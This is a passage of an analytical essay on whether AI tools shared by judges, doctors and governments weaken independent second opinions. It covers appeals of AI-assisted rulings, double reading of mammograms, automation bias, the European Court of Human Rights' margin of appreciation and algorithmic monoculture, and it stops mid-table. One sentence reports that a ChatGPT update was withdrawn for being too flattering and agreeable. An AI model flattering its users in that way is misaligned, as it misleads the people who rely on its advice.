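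The worker's lawyer can still find the other five if she does her research elsewhere. A mistake by the tool about the facts would be harder to correct on appeal. If its summary of the testimony left out a colleague who heard the worker complain within a week, the judge might find that she had waited two months, and an appeals court would usually accept that finding. But the worker knows that her colleague testified, even if every summary leaves him out, and her lawyer can show the judges the right page of the transcript.

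An appeals court may not gain much by asking a second AI tool whether the trial judge reasoned well. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves, so the court's tool might rate a ruling too highly if a similar tool had drafted it.

The Fifth Circuit criticised Wingate's reasoning as well as his citations. In passages reprinted by National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court complained that he had accepted the plaintiffs' claims "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants". But it could not tell where this fault came from, and blamed the district court or, "being charitable, its AI agent", a phrase also quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). One of the three judges did not join this part of the opinion. Judges often disagree about reasoning when no AI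 is involved, so the ruling is weak evidence that appeals courts can recognise an AI tool's slant.

An Italian case suggests how difficult it is to challenge a ruling on the grounds that AI may have shaped it. A judge in Oristano, Sardinia, left part of a chatbot's reply in a civil judgment, which reads roughly, in English, "Perfect. I'll write you the reasons paragraph in the style of a judgment." The losing company appealed, but three judges in Cagliari upheld the judgment. L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* reports that they did not consider this sentence proof that the judge had let the machine interpret the law or weigh the evidence. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*.

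The Cagliari court had a reasonable argument. La Verità's *Giudice usa l’Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes more of the chatbot's reply, which promised a paragraph consistent with the approach the judge wanted to adopt. This suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach, but doesn't show whether the chatbot had helped with the choice. The head of an Italian lawyers' association told the newspaper that the ruling was inconsistent, because courts have punished lawyers who used AI carelessly. But many of those lawyers had cited invented cases, whereas the complaint about the Oristano judgment was that a chatbot had written part of it.

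Almost no appeal will succeed if the losing party has to prove that the judge delegated the decision. Nobody outside the judge's office normally knows what the judge typed or in what order, and a more careful judge would have deleted the chatbot's sentence. A losing party does better to attack the judge's reasons, as in any other appeal, and the result then depends on whether the appeals judges can see what is wrong with those reasons.

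Published counts of AI errors in court also include only the errors that somebody noticed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher cited by CBS News, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents worldwide in which AI invented material for a legal case. A one-sided summary is far harder to notice than a fake case. If lawyers and judges start checking every citation, the count will probably fall, even if the tools' reasoning is as slanted as before.

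### Should appeals courts look harder?

Scott Schlegel, a judge on a state court of appeal in Louisiana, has suggested changing the standard of review. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, he argues for a fresh look at every part of a decision that AI helped to make, including the facts and the rulings on evidence. Appeals courts defer to a trial judge who watched the witnesses and can explain how she weighed what they said. Schlegel doubts that they owe the same deference to an AI system, whose workings nobody can examine and whose training data may contain hidden biases. He accepts that fresh review would mean more work for appeals courts and could slow cases down.

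His argument is persuasive when a tool has weighed the evidence or recommended an amount of damages. It is weaker when a judge has listened to the witnesses, made up her mind and then used AI to tidy the wording. Appeals judges work mainly from a transcript, so deciding the facts afresh would replace her judgment with a less well-informed one.

The appeals court would also have to know that the trial judge had used AI. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reviewed a ruling on Texas election law by Xavier Rodriguez, the judge who has described using AI to prepare for hearings and draft rulings. He had told the Wall Street Journal that he used it on some aspects of an election case. In a footnote reproduced in Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, the appeals court wrote, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." Disclosure rules may not help, since CalMatters found that the Los Angeles and Riverside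 courts require disclosure only for documents written entirely by generative AI. Schlegel's proposal could also make judges less willing to say that they had used an AI tool, because their findings would then be reviewed more closely.

Fresh review does not guarantee independent review either. Under American rules, the appeals court already reviews the question about the dismissed worker's deadline afresh, and it still goes wrong because its tool omits the same rulings. In the worked example, suppose fresh review let the court catch 80% of the mistakes that did not come from the tool, up from 60%, but still only 10% of those that did. Then 5.5% of cases would remain wrongly decided. If the court instead kept the old standard of review but caught 60% of both kinds of mistake, the figure would be 4%.

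Fresh review could even make the two courts more alike. Appeals judges who had to review whole trial records would have far more to read, and an AI summary would be an obvious way to save time. If they used the trial judge's tool, the appeal would take longer and cost more without giving the losing party a second opinion. Schlegel's rule would work best if it also required appeals judges to read the disputed evidence themselves, at least for findings that AI had helped to make. That would limit the extra work to where a shared mistake is most likely.

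## When does a second opinion add anything to the first?

Medicine has better evidence than the law about what a second judgment adds, because a biopsy or a later illness often shows which doctor was right. Some screening programmes also have two people check every case, whether or not anyone complains.

### How often do second opinions differ?

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary-care practices referred them to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and was distinctly different in 21%.

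This does not mean that a fifth of all diagnoses are wrong, because primary-care staff often refer the patients who puzzle them. The sample was also unusual because, according to Mayo Clinic, it included every referral from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an equal number of other referrals. The study compared the two diagnoses only with each other, so it can't show how often the Mayo doctors were wrong.

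Second opinions change less in some other groups. Studies in the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* found a changed diagnosis in 13% to 15% of patients. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, 13 of 120 cancer patients got a new diagnosis that mattered for their treatment, ranging from 1 in 30 for colorectal cancer to 5 in 30 for head and neck cancers.

The second doctor's training may matter as much as getting a second opinion at all. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* compared surgeons' diagnoses of 485 patients with those that another surgeon and a rehabilitation doctor reached together. The diagnoses agreed in 53% of cases, and in 18% of patients the pair decided that the problem was not in the spine. Another spine surgeon working alone might have been less likely to look for a cause outside the spine.

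### Two readers for each mammogram

In much of Europe, two trained readers examine every breast-screening X-ray and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed the results for 805,206 women in England. Of the 7,055 cancers that screening found, the second reader alone spotted 627, or 8.9%.

The first readers wanted to recall 4.8% of the women, and 6.2% of the women had at least one reader who wanted to recall them. But the centres sent disagreements to arbitration, in which one or more further readers decide, and this reduced the figure to 4.1%. The programme therefore found more cancers than a single reader would have while recalling fewer women.

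Without arbitration, a second reader causes more false alarms. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms in a Dutch programme that recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. The second readers added 82 cancers to the first readers' 616, but recalled another 530 women who did not have cancer. Some of the extra cancers may not have needed finding, because in both countries they tended to be of lower grade, and some tumours of this kind would never have made the woman ill.

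### Why agreement is worth more from a blind reader

A blind second reader cannot see what the first decided. This protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one meets.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, second readers who could see that decision also recalled her 74.7% of the time, while blinded readers did so 69.8% of the time. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, blinding made no difference.

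The effect was modest, with no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. The centres that used blinding also differed in other ways, since even their first readers recalled fewer women. But Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in a programme without arbitration, where blind double reading caught 83% of cancers and unblinded double reading caught 76%. Blinding also led to more biopsies of healthy tissue.

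A second opinion adds less information when the second doctor sometimes copies the first. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having cancer after a first doctor diagnoses it. A second doctor who judges alone would diagnose cancer in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If she agrees with the first doctor, the odds of cancer rise eightfold (0.8/0.1), which raises the chance to 89%. Suppose instead that she follows the first doctor in half of all cases, chosen at random. She will then confirm his diagnosis in 90% of the patients who have cancer and 55% of those who don't, so her agreement raises the chance only to 62%.

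| Second doctor | Chance of cancer if she agrees | Chance of cancer if she disagrees | How often she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 89% | 18% | 55% |
| Follows the first doctor half the time | 62% | 18% | about 28% |
| Always follows the first doctor | 50% | never happens | 0% |

Copying makes her disagreement rarer, but it is as informative in the second row as in the first, because she disagrees only when she has judged for herself.

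The second doctor still needs the scans and blood tests, but she should avoid the first doctor's conclusion until she has reached her own. Even then, she will share any error in the evidence, such as a scan with another patient's name on it.

### What happened when AI joined the readers?

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read each low-scoring mammogram and two read each high-scoring one, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

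Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI support and 5.0 in the group screened without it. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this as fewer missed cancers. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial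 achieved its main aim, which was to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure. AI-supported screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, a gap less likely to be due to chance.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that people with a shared adviser can outperform two people without one. But it didn't test AI as an independent second opinion. The radiologists could see the system's marks, and if the system gave a tumour a low score, only one radiologist looked at it.

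*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an independent AI opinion. The researchers took past mammograms from two London screening centres, each originally read by two people, and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it. The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers, with half as many human readings for the 45,602 women in the analysis.

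A second opinion that differs from the first is useful only if someone can tell when it is right. Much of what the AI system added disappeared in arbitration. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the system had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors originally diagnosed only between screenings or at the next one. Two human readers had flagged about 14% of them. After arbitration, the figures were about 8% and 6%. The arbitrators had some reason for doubt, because the system also raised many false alarms. It had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cancers where the system was overruled and the researchers could check.

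### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) defines automation bias as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. It differs from anchoring, which can occur with any first opinion, including a colleague's. A doctor who reads an AI tool's verdict before looking at the scan may be subject to both.

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

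This experiment may exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately made three in ten of the later suggestions wrong. A smaller experiment from July 2026 used a commercial AI tool's real mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases on their own and then again with the tool six weeks later. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Many of these readers therefore missed a cancer they had previously found on their own. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

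The readers resisted the tool's false alarms much better. For healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, they gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. A reader can examine a false mark and reject it, but when the tool fails to mark something, she has no mark to check. Similarly, if an official asks a chatbot for the objections to a bill and it leaves one out, nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

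Some doctors are more critical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI system or another radiologist, and the researchers randomly chose whether to tell them which. The odds that they would overturn a mistaken reading were about twice as high when the AI system had made it. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew the source. But the AI system's first readings contained more false alarms, so the final decisions were right 80.8% of the time with AI as the first reader and 85.0% with a human.

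The benefit of a second opinion also depends on the experience of the person asking for it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. Less experienced people may therefore have the most to gain from an AI adviser but also be the least able to notice its mistakes.

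### Is an AI system's disagreement a second opinion?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Many philosophers think that a doctor who disagrees with a peer should become less confident in her own diagnosis. A diagnostic AI system can match her accuracy, but she cannot question it as she would a colleague, and it cannot be held responsible for a patient's injury. If her decision turns out to be wrong, she has either ignored the system's warning or acted on a judgment she could not properly examine.

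Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for doctors whose diagnoses are checked by an AI system. The doctor in charge may go ahead if the system confirms her diagnosis, but should ask a human colleague for a second opinion if it disagrees. People who can explain themselves then remain responsible for the decision.

Arbitrating only disagreements sends human attention to the cases most likely to need it, but it can add to the arbitrators' work. At the London centre that used this rule, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158.

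A more serious problem is that nobody reviews the mistakes that the doctor and the AI system share. Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in a reply, *Agree to Disagree*, that agreement needs scrutiny too. How much scrutiny it needs depends on whether the doctor judged first. Suppose she and the AI system each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 1%, and those patients go home without a second human opinion. If she sees the system's result first, accepts half of its misses without question and misses 10% of the rest herself, they both miss the same 5.5%.

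### Asking the same adviser twice

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. He said he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, responded that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

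Kristersson still made the decisions, and his questions were sensible. His staff could check what other countries had done, and asking for the opposite view is a good way to find objections. But whether ChatGPT gave him a second opinion depended on where the first one came from. If an aide had used ChatGPT to write the proposal, Kristersson would have been consulting the same adviser again, and a second opinion adds nothing if its errors always coincide with those of the first.

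A chatbot that knows the user's view is also like a second reader who has seen the first reader's conclusion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. A minister who asks "Is my plan sound?" invites a flattering answer more than one who describes the problem and asks what to do.

Asking one model twice has some use, because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so two separate conversations, or runs, can reach different conclusions. Suppose a model answers a hundred yes-or-no questions about the effects of a policy. It always gets 70 right and always gets 10 wrong, and on the other 20 it is equally likely to say yes or no. On average it gets 80 right.

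If an official asks the model each of the 100 questions twice, the two answers will agree on about 90 questions, and 75 of those answers will be right. Agreement therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to 83%. If a separate adviser with independent errors, also right 80% of the time, agreed with the model, the chance would be 94% (0.64/0.68). The model's two answers will differ on about ten questions, and each of those answers has only a 50% chance of being right, so the official learns which answers not to rely on. But she will never discover the ten questions that the model always gets wrong by asking it again.

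Two different answers to a moral question need not mean that either is mistaken. If an official asks a chatbot twice whether to ban begging and gets opposite answers, the considerations may be finely balanced, or the model may be sensitive to small changes in wording. Either way, she has a reason to work through the arguments herself. If ten runs all support the ban, that should not reassure her much, because no test can reveal a moral error that all ten share. She would do better to ask someone who sees the problem from a different position, such as a person who begs or a shelter worker, preferably before telling them what the chatbot recommended.

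## How much moral disagreement between nations should a shared court allow?

In most of Europe, someone who has lost in all of her own country's courts can still take her case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Court hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 countries. It can declare that a national law violates the Convention, but it cannot repeal or replace the law. The country has to do that itself, and a committee of ministers from the member states checks whether it has.

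Many of these complaints raise moral questions that the 46 countries answer differently. If the judges gave one answer for all the countries, any moral error they made would apply in all of them at once. But if they accepted whatever each country decided, the Convention would protect nobody from their own country's moral errors. Their compromise is the margin of appreciation, the latitude that the Court leaves to states in applying the Convention.

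### A schoolbook, a headscarf and a crucifix

In 1971 a London publisher, Richard Handyside, printed 20,000 copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with 26 pages on sex. Police seized about 1,200 copies, and a magistrates' court fined him £50 for possessing obscene books for sale and ordered the police to destroy them. The book circulated freely in most of the Convention's member states. In the *Handyside case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found, by thirteen votes to one, no violation of his freedom of expression. The majority reasoned that European laws contained no uniform conception of morals, and that an international judge was in a worse position to say what morals required in Britain than the national authorities, who were in "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries".

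Foster's *Fifty years after Handyside* describes this margin as wide. The Court limited it by keeping the final say and insisting that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But the judges made little use of the comparison with other countries. Someone could have asked whether the book had harmed any teenagers in Denmark, where it had been on sale since 1969. The Court took the other countries' tolerance to mean only that they had judged differently. Hermann Mosler, the dissenting judge, noted that about 90% of the copies had reached the public anyway, and found it hard to see why London needed a measure that other parts of the United Kingdom had not needed. According to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*, the uncensored text came out in Britain in 2014.

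The second case concerned a medical student at Istanbul University who wore a headscarf as a religious duty. In February 1998 the university told staff to turn away students who wore one, and in March it barred her from an oncology exam. In *Leyla Şahin v. Turkey* (2005), she argued that no European state banned headscarves at university. The Court answered that states took varied approaches to religious symbols in education, so the choice had to be left "up to a point" to Turkey. It accepted that in a mainly Muslim country with extremist movements, a ban could protect secularism and women who chose not to cover their hair. It found no violation of her freedom of religion. Françoise Tulkens, the only dissenting judge, objected that apart from references to Turkey's history, European supervision seemed to be missing from the judgment. Turkish universities began to admit students with headscarves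 again in 2010.

In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), a mother objected to the crucifixes in her sons' classrooms at a state school. Seven judges had unanimously agreed with her in 2009. Italy asked for a rehearing, ten other countries intervened to support it, and a larger panel reversed the ruling by fifteen votes to two. The majority called a crucifix on a wall an essentially passive symbol and left the decision to Italy, as long as its schools did not indoctrinate children. Most states had no specific rule about religious symbols in state schools, and the judges thought this lack of consensus supported giving states a wide margin of discretion. The court had applied the same doctrine when it let Turkey keep a religious symbol out of the classroom.

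### What makes the margin wider or narrower?

The Court has never published a formula for the width of the margin, but *In defense of deference* (Follesdal 2021) identifies several patterns in the Court's judgments.

| The margin tends to be wider when | The margin tends to be narrower when |
|---|---|
| a state weighs a right against public safety or the economy | the right is central to a person's identity or private life |
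| two Convention rights conflict, such as free speech and privacy | democracy depends on the right, as it does on press freedom |
| the answer depends on local traditions or threats | the state never weighed the interests on each side |
| European laws differ | most European states protect the right |

States have hardly any margin on torture or slavery.

The original Convention did not mention the margin of appreciation. Some governments complained that the Court interfered too much, for example by objecting to Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. In 2012 the member states agreed to write the doctrine into the treaty. Protocol 15 amends the preamble to state that countries have the primary responsibility for protecting Convention rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation in doing so, under the Court's supervision. Every member state had to ratify the protocol, so it did not enter into force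 until 1 August 2021. The protocol gives the margin a firmer legal basis but does not define how wide it should be.

The last row of the table describes the effect of a European consensus, which is agreement among the laws of most member states. A former judge interviewed for *Judicial Deference Allows European Consensus to Emerge* (Dothan, 2018) said that the Court's researchers often survey the laws of most or all member states before an important case. A large majority can count as a consensus, and so can a slim one if more countries are moving the same way.

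Whether judges find a consensus among countries can depend on how they word the question. When the Court ruled on prisoners' votes in *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), 18 countries let all prisoners vote, 13 let none vote and 12 barred only some. A majority of 30 of the 43 therefore had no blanket ban like Britain's, but a majority of 25 stopped at least some prisoners from voting. In the headscarf case, countries were nearly unanimous on the student's question about universities but differed on the Court's broader question about religious symbols in education. Follesdal warns that judges may find a consensus, or fail to find one, to support a conclusion they want for other reasons.

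### Why defer to states at all?

One justification for deferring to national parliaments is that voters can remove a parliament that restricts their freedom too much, but not the judges in Strasbourg. Lemmens (2018), in *The Margin of Appreciation in the ECtHR’s Case Law*, explains that judges may also defer out of respect for the separation of powers, since weighing rights against state interests is partly a political task. This democratic justification is strongest when a parliament has debated the question and everyone affected could take part. It gives little support for deferring on restrictions of political speech, because voters need free debate to correct their parliament's mistakes.

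Another justification is local knowledge. Turkish officials presumably knew better than a judge from Norway or Portugal whether students in Istanbul felt pressure to wear a headscarf. But knowing a country well does not make someone good at weighing one right against another. Follesdal points out that national authorities may be too used to their own arrangements to notice alternatives that have worked abroad.

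The third justification is respect for moral difference. In a 2010 case about Belgian juries, the Court said it was not its task to standardise Europe's legal systems. Similar reasoning applies to moral questions if, in some moral disagreements, neither side is mistaken. But people within a country disagree too. The Istanbul student did not share her government's view of secularism, so respecting Turkey's moral outlook meant overriding hers.

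These reasons can conflict. A dictatorship might know its own country well but have no democratic claim to deference. Follesdal therefore adds the condition that the Court should defer only if national authorities have in good faith carried out a proportionality test, asking whether a restriction serves its aim and whether a milder one would be enough. A state that has never asked these questions has not used the local knowledge or democratic debate that would justify deferring to it.

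### Are minorities and rights safe under the margin?

Eyal Benvenisti, a professor of international law, argued in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999) that states should get no margin when a majority's interests conflict with a minority's. The democratic justification for a margin fails there because the minority keeps losing the votes. Waiting for a European consensus may not help, since majorities in other countries may treat the same minority badly.

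In reply, Dothan cites some evidence that the Court already narrows the margin in cases about minorities, and studies finding that it often uses consensus to protect them. This fairly answers the claim that the doctrine always works against minorities, but there are serious exceptions. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Court accepted a French ban on covering the face in public, though only Belgium had a similar law at the time. The ban mainly affected a very small number of Muslim women.

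The legal philosopher George Letsas makes a more basic objection in *Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation* (2006). He argues that a right should protect people from a majority that merely disapproves of how they live. If the Court accepts that disapproval as a reason for restricting the right, the right depends on the opinions it was supposed to guard against. Jan De Meyer, a judge on the Court, had already complained about the margin of appreciation in 1997. Lemmens quotes his wish that his colleagues would abandon "this hackneyed phrase" and the relativism it implied.

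Defenders can reply that the Convention itself allows states to limit many rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society". Somebody has to decide what is necessary, and a margin lets the state decide first without making the right optional. This is a good reply when a newspaper's freedom conflicts with a patient's privacy, because any ruling limits one right to protect another. It is weaker when a state limits a right only because the majority finds its exercise distasteful. The schoolbook case is hard to classify because the English court was protecting children but had little evidence of harm beyond conflicting expert opinions.

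### Can a count of European laws be evidence of what is right?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Other States* (2006) that if many states have adopted a rule, this can be evidence that the rule is a good one. They apply the jury theorem to states, which works only if several premises are true:

1. There is a right answer, and the states are choosing between two options.
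2. Each state has considered the question and is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The states are similar enough for a rule that suits most of them to suit the one in question.
4. They decided independently.

Dothan uses the same reasoning to defend the Court's reliance on European consensus. The Convention had 47 member states when he wrote, before Russia was expelled in 2022. If each state was right 60% of the time and all the premises held, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

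Follesdal rejects the argument partly because of the first premise. Human rights rule out some laws without picking a single best one, so two countries with different jury systems may both be right. Dothan can answer that the Court usually faces a narrower question, such as whether a particular ban violates the Convention. But he accepts that a choice among three options can leave no majority to follow. Suppose three countries rank the rules on prisoners' votes as follows:

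| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | All vote | Some vote | None vote |
| Country B | Some vote | None vote | All vote |
| Country C | None vote | All vote | Some vote |

Two of the three countries prefer "all" to "some", two prefer "some" to "none", and two prefer "none" to "all". So whichever rule the Court chose, two of the three would prefer another.

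The French ban on face coverings tested the second premise. Most European countries allowed women to cover their faces, but the Court found no consensus because many of those countries had never considered a ban. Dothan agrees with the Court that a law is not evidence of a country's judgment if nobody chose it. Two dissenting judges argued that countries without a ban evidently saw no need for one. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what each parliament had discussed, which a table of current laws does not show.

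The similarity of European countries is a reason for using their laws rather than the whole world's. Dothan notes that the member states are democracies in one region and many share a heritage. He thinks the Court should defer to a country that differs in a relevant way, and gives Turkey's ban on headscarves as an example. But the third and fourth premises are in tension, because countries with the same religion, schooling and legal traditions are more likely to need the same rule and also more likely to make the same mistake.

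### Can deference make states more independent?

European governments do look at each other's laws, and Follesdal sees this copying as another reason to reject the argument. Dothan thinks the margin of appreciation can reduce the copying. This is surprising, because people usually see the margin and the consensus as rivals.

He gives two reasons why governments copy each other. First, they want a good policy quickly, and the Court takes years to say what most of Europe does. It may put off a sensitive case for fear that an angry government will ignore the judgment or attack the Court. If it can describe the consensus and still let the government win, it has less reason to delay, and other governments can wait for its guidance instead of copying a neighbour. Second, governments fear losing in Strasbourg. If they expect the Court to side with the majority, each will try to guess where the majority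 is heading, and all of them may adopt a law that few would have chosen alone. A government that expects the Court to warn it before ruling against it can safely make up its own mind.

Dothan's main example is Britain's refusal to change the recorded sex on transgender people's birth certificates. In 1986 the Court found no violation but said the law needed to be kept under review, and it repeated this in 1990. In 1998 it noted that only four of 37 countries surveyed forbade such changes, but still found no violation on this point. By the time it ruled against Britain in 2002, Britain had received plenty of warning and transgender people there had waited sixteen years.

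This history shows that the Court can use the margin to give a warning. It doesn't show that other governments copied each other less as a result, which Dothan does not measure. He also recognises that governments may put less work into a law if they expect the Court to replace it soon, but replies that a large group can be reliable even if each member is only slightly better than chance. That is too optimistic for a group of 47 states. If each were right 55% of the time, their majority would be right only about 75% of the time.

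### What if most states share a prejudice?

Dothan argues that countries' prejudices will tend to cancel out in a consensus, because countries may discriminate in different ways. Suppose a third of them deny minorities a fair trial, another third restrict minorities' speech and the rest invade their privacy. Two thirds of the countries then protect each right, so a Court that follows the majority will protect all three.

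This works only if the countries' prejudices differ. Several European countries have given Roma children a worse education than other children, and in the 1950s many still punished sex between men. If each of 47 states has a 40% chance of treating a group justly, the chance that most of them will is about 8%. In that case, a country picked at random is five times as likely to be right as the majority. Dothan says the opposite, that where a prejudice is common, any individual country would be even less trustworthy than the majority. His claim is more plausible about the country defending itself, since it has an interest in the answer.

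Dothan accepts that the Court may sometimes have to rely on moral principles instead, though he worries that contested principles will make its rulings look arbitrary. Follesdal suggests a more modest use of other countries' laws. When a few states start to protect a group that everyone had overlooked, the judges should find out why. The states' reasons matter more than their number, and one country with a strong argument may be enough.

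### When ministries and courts use one model

Dothan wrote before chatbots became popular and does not discuss AI, so applying his argument to a shared adviser is an inference. Officials in some Convention countries have consulted chatbots, including the Swedish prime minister and the judge in Oristano, but this is not evidence that European laws have become more alike.

Suppose 47 states have to decide whether newspapers must remove a convicted person's name from their online archives after ten years. Each state follows the same AI model half the time, just as the nine judges copied one source in half of their cases, and both the model and the states' own judgments are right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only about 60% of the time, compared with 92% if every state had judged alone. The states' independent decisions add almost nothing, because in so large a group the majority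 nearly always matches the model's answer.

The agreement would also look stronger than before. About 28 of the 47 states typically reach the right answer when they judge alone, but about 33 reach the wrong one when half of them follow a mistaken model. The Court's researchers could easily take agreement among 33 states for a consensus. If the model had given too much weight to privacy and too little to the public record, the Court might narrow the margin and rule against a country that had kept its archives intact, even though that country may have been one of the few to think the question through.

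The margin of appreciation would remain in Protocol 15 whatever advice governments took, but it preserves variety only if countries use it to make different laws. In the schoolbook case, Britain and Denmark disagreed because their officials had formed different views. If officials in both countries had taken their view from one AI model, the Court would have had no disagreement to consider.

A shared model would also weaken the reasons for deferring. The Court trusted British judges on morals because of their contact with life in Britain, but a ministry that relies on a model trained largely on foreign text may know little more about local opinion than the Court does. Follesdal's proportionality test would also become easier to pass, because a model can write a detailed comparison of a ban with milder alternatives even if no one in the ministry considered those alternatives. A national court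 that uses the same model may not notice the comparison's flaws.

If the model's advice leaves out the people a rule harms, no ministry will propose to protect them. Their complaints might then never produce a disagreement between countries, and the Court may find no consensus in their favour. A single country that listened to them could give the judges the kind of discovery Follesdal has in mind. The judges would still need to know how each law came about, but Follesdal reports that Dean Spielmann, a former president of the Court, has said it lacks information about legislative histories. Ministries that do not record their use of AI would make those histories harder to reconstruct.

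## When is one shared adviser better than many separate ones?

When a country works out a moral question for itself, an international court may learn from the result, but the country's own people suffer if the answer is wrong. A shared adviser might spare them this if it is right more often than the officials who consult it. It could also lead officials to treat similar cases alike, and its developer could fix a fault for everyone at once.

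### Accuracy, equal treatment and repair

A shared adviser can be more accurate than separate human judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of bail in New York City in which simple statistical models predicted better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court. But a shared adviser is not always more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the Metaculus community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three language models (0.161). Newer models may do better.

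Manchanda and colleagues' study shows how unequally separate judges can treat people. It covers 22,361 cases in Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates chose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond and requiring cash bail. A magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but two magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so whether a 20-year-old had to post cash bail could depend on who was on duty.

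Some of these differences may have had good reasons. When the researchers read the records of a sample of decisions that no simple rule explained, they found mistakes in the data, charges from other counties, and details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database left out. A tool that used the same database would miss those details too.

Still, this inequality did the county little good. Its magistrates were applying the same law to the same population and were not testing different approaches to see which worked. A shared adviser could have made their decisions more consistent without ending a useful experiment. The case for consistency is weaker between Texas and Ohio, which may have different bail laws on purpose. Consistency also doesn't help if the adviser is too harsh on everyone under 25.

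Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm, because the results follow directly from its rankings. Someone who wanted to change how Houston's magistrates treat young defendants would have to persuade them one by one, whereas a developer could correct a shared tool once. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and a bad update would reach every courtroom as quickly as a correction.

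### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if nothing unusual goes wrong. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The two human evaluators make independent mistakes, but firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

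A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A human evaluator ranks her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm 70% of the time. Otherwise they rank her too low for either firm to hire her. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The other firm uses its evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
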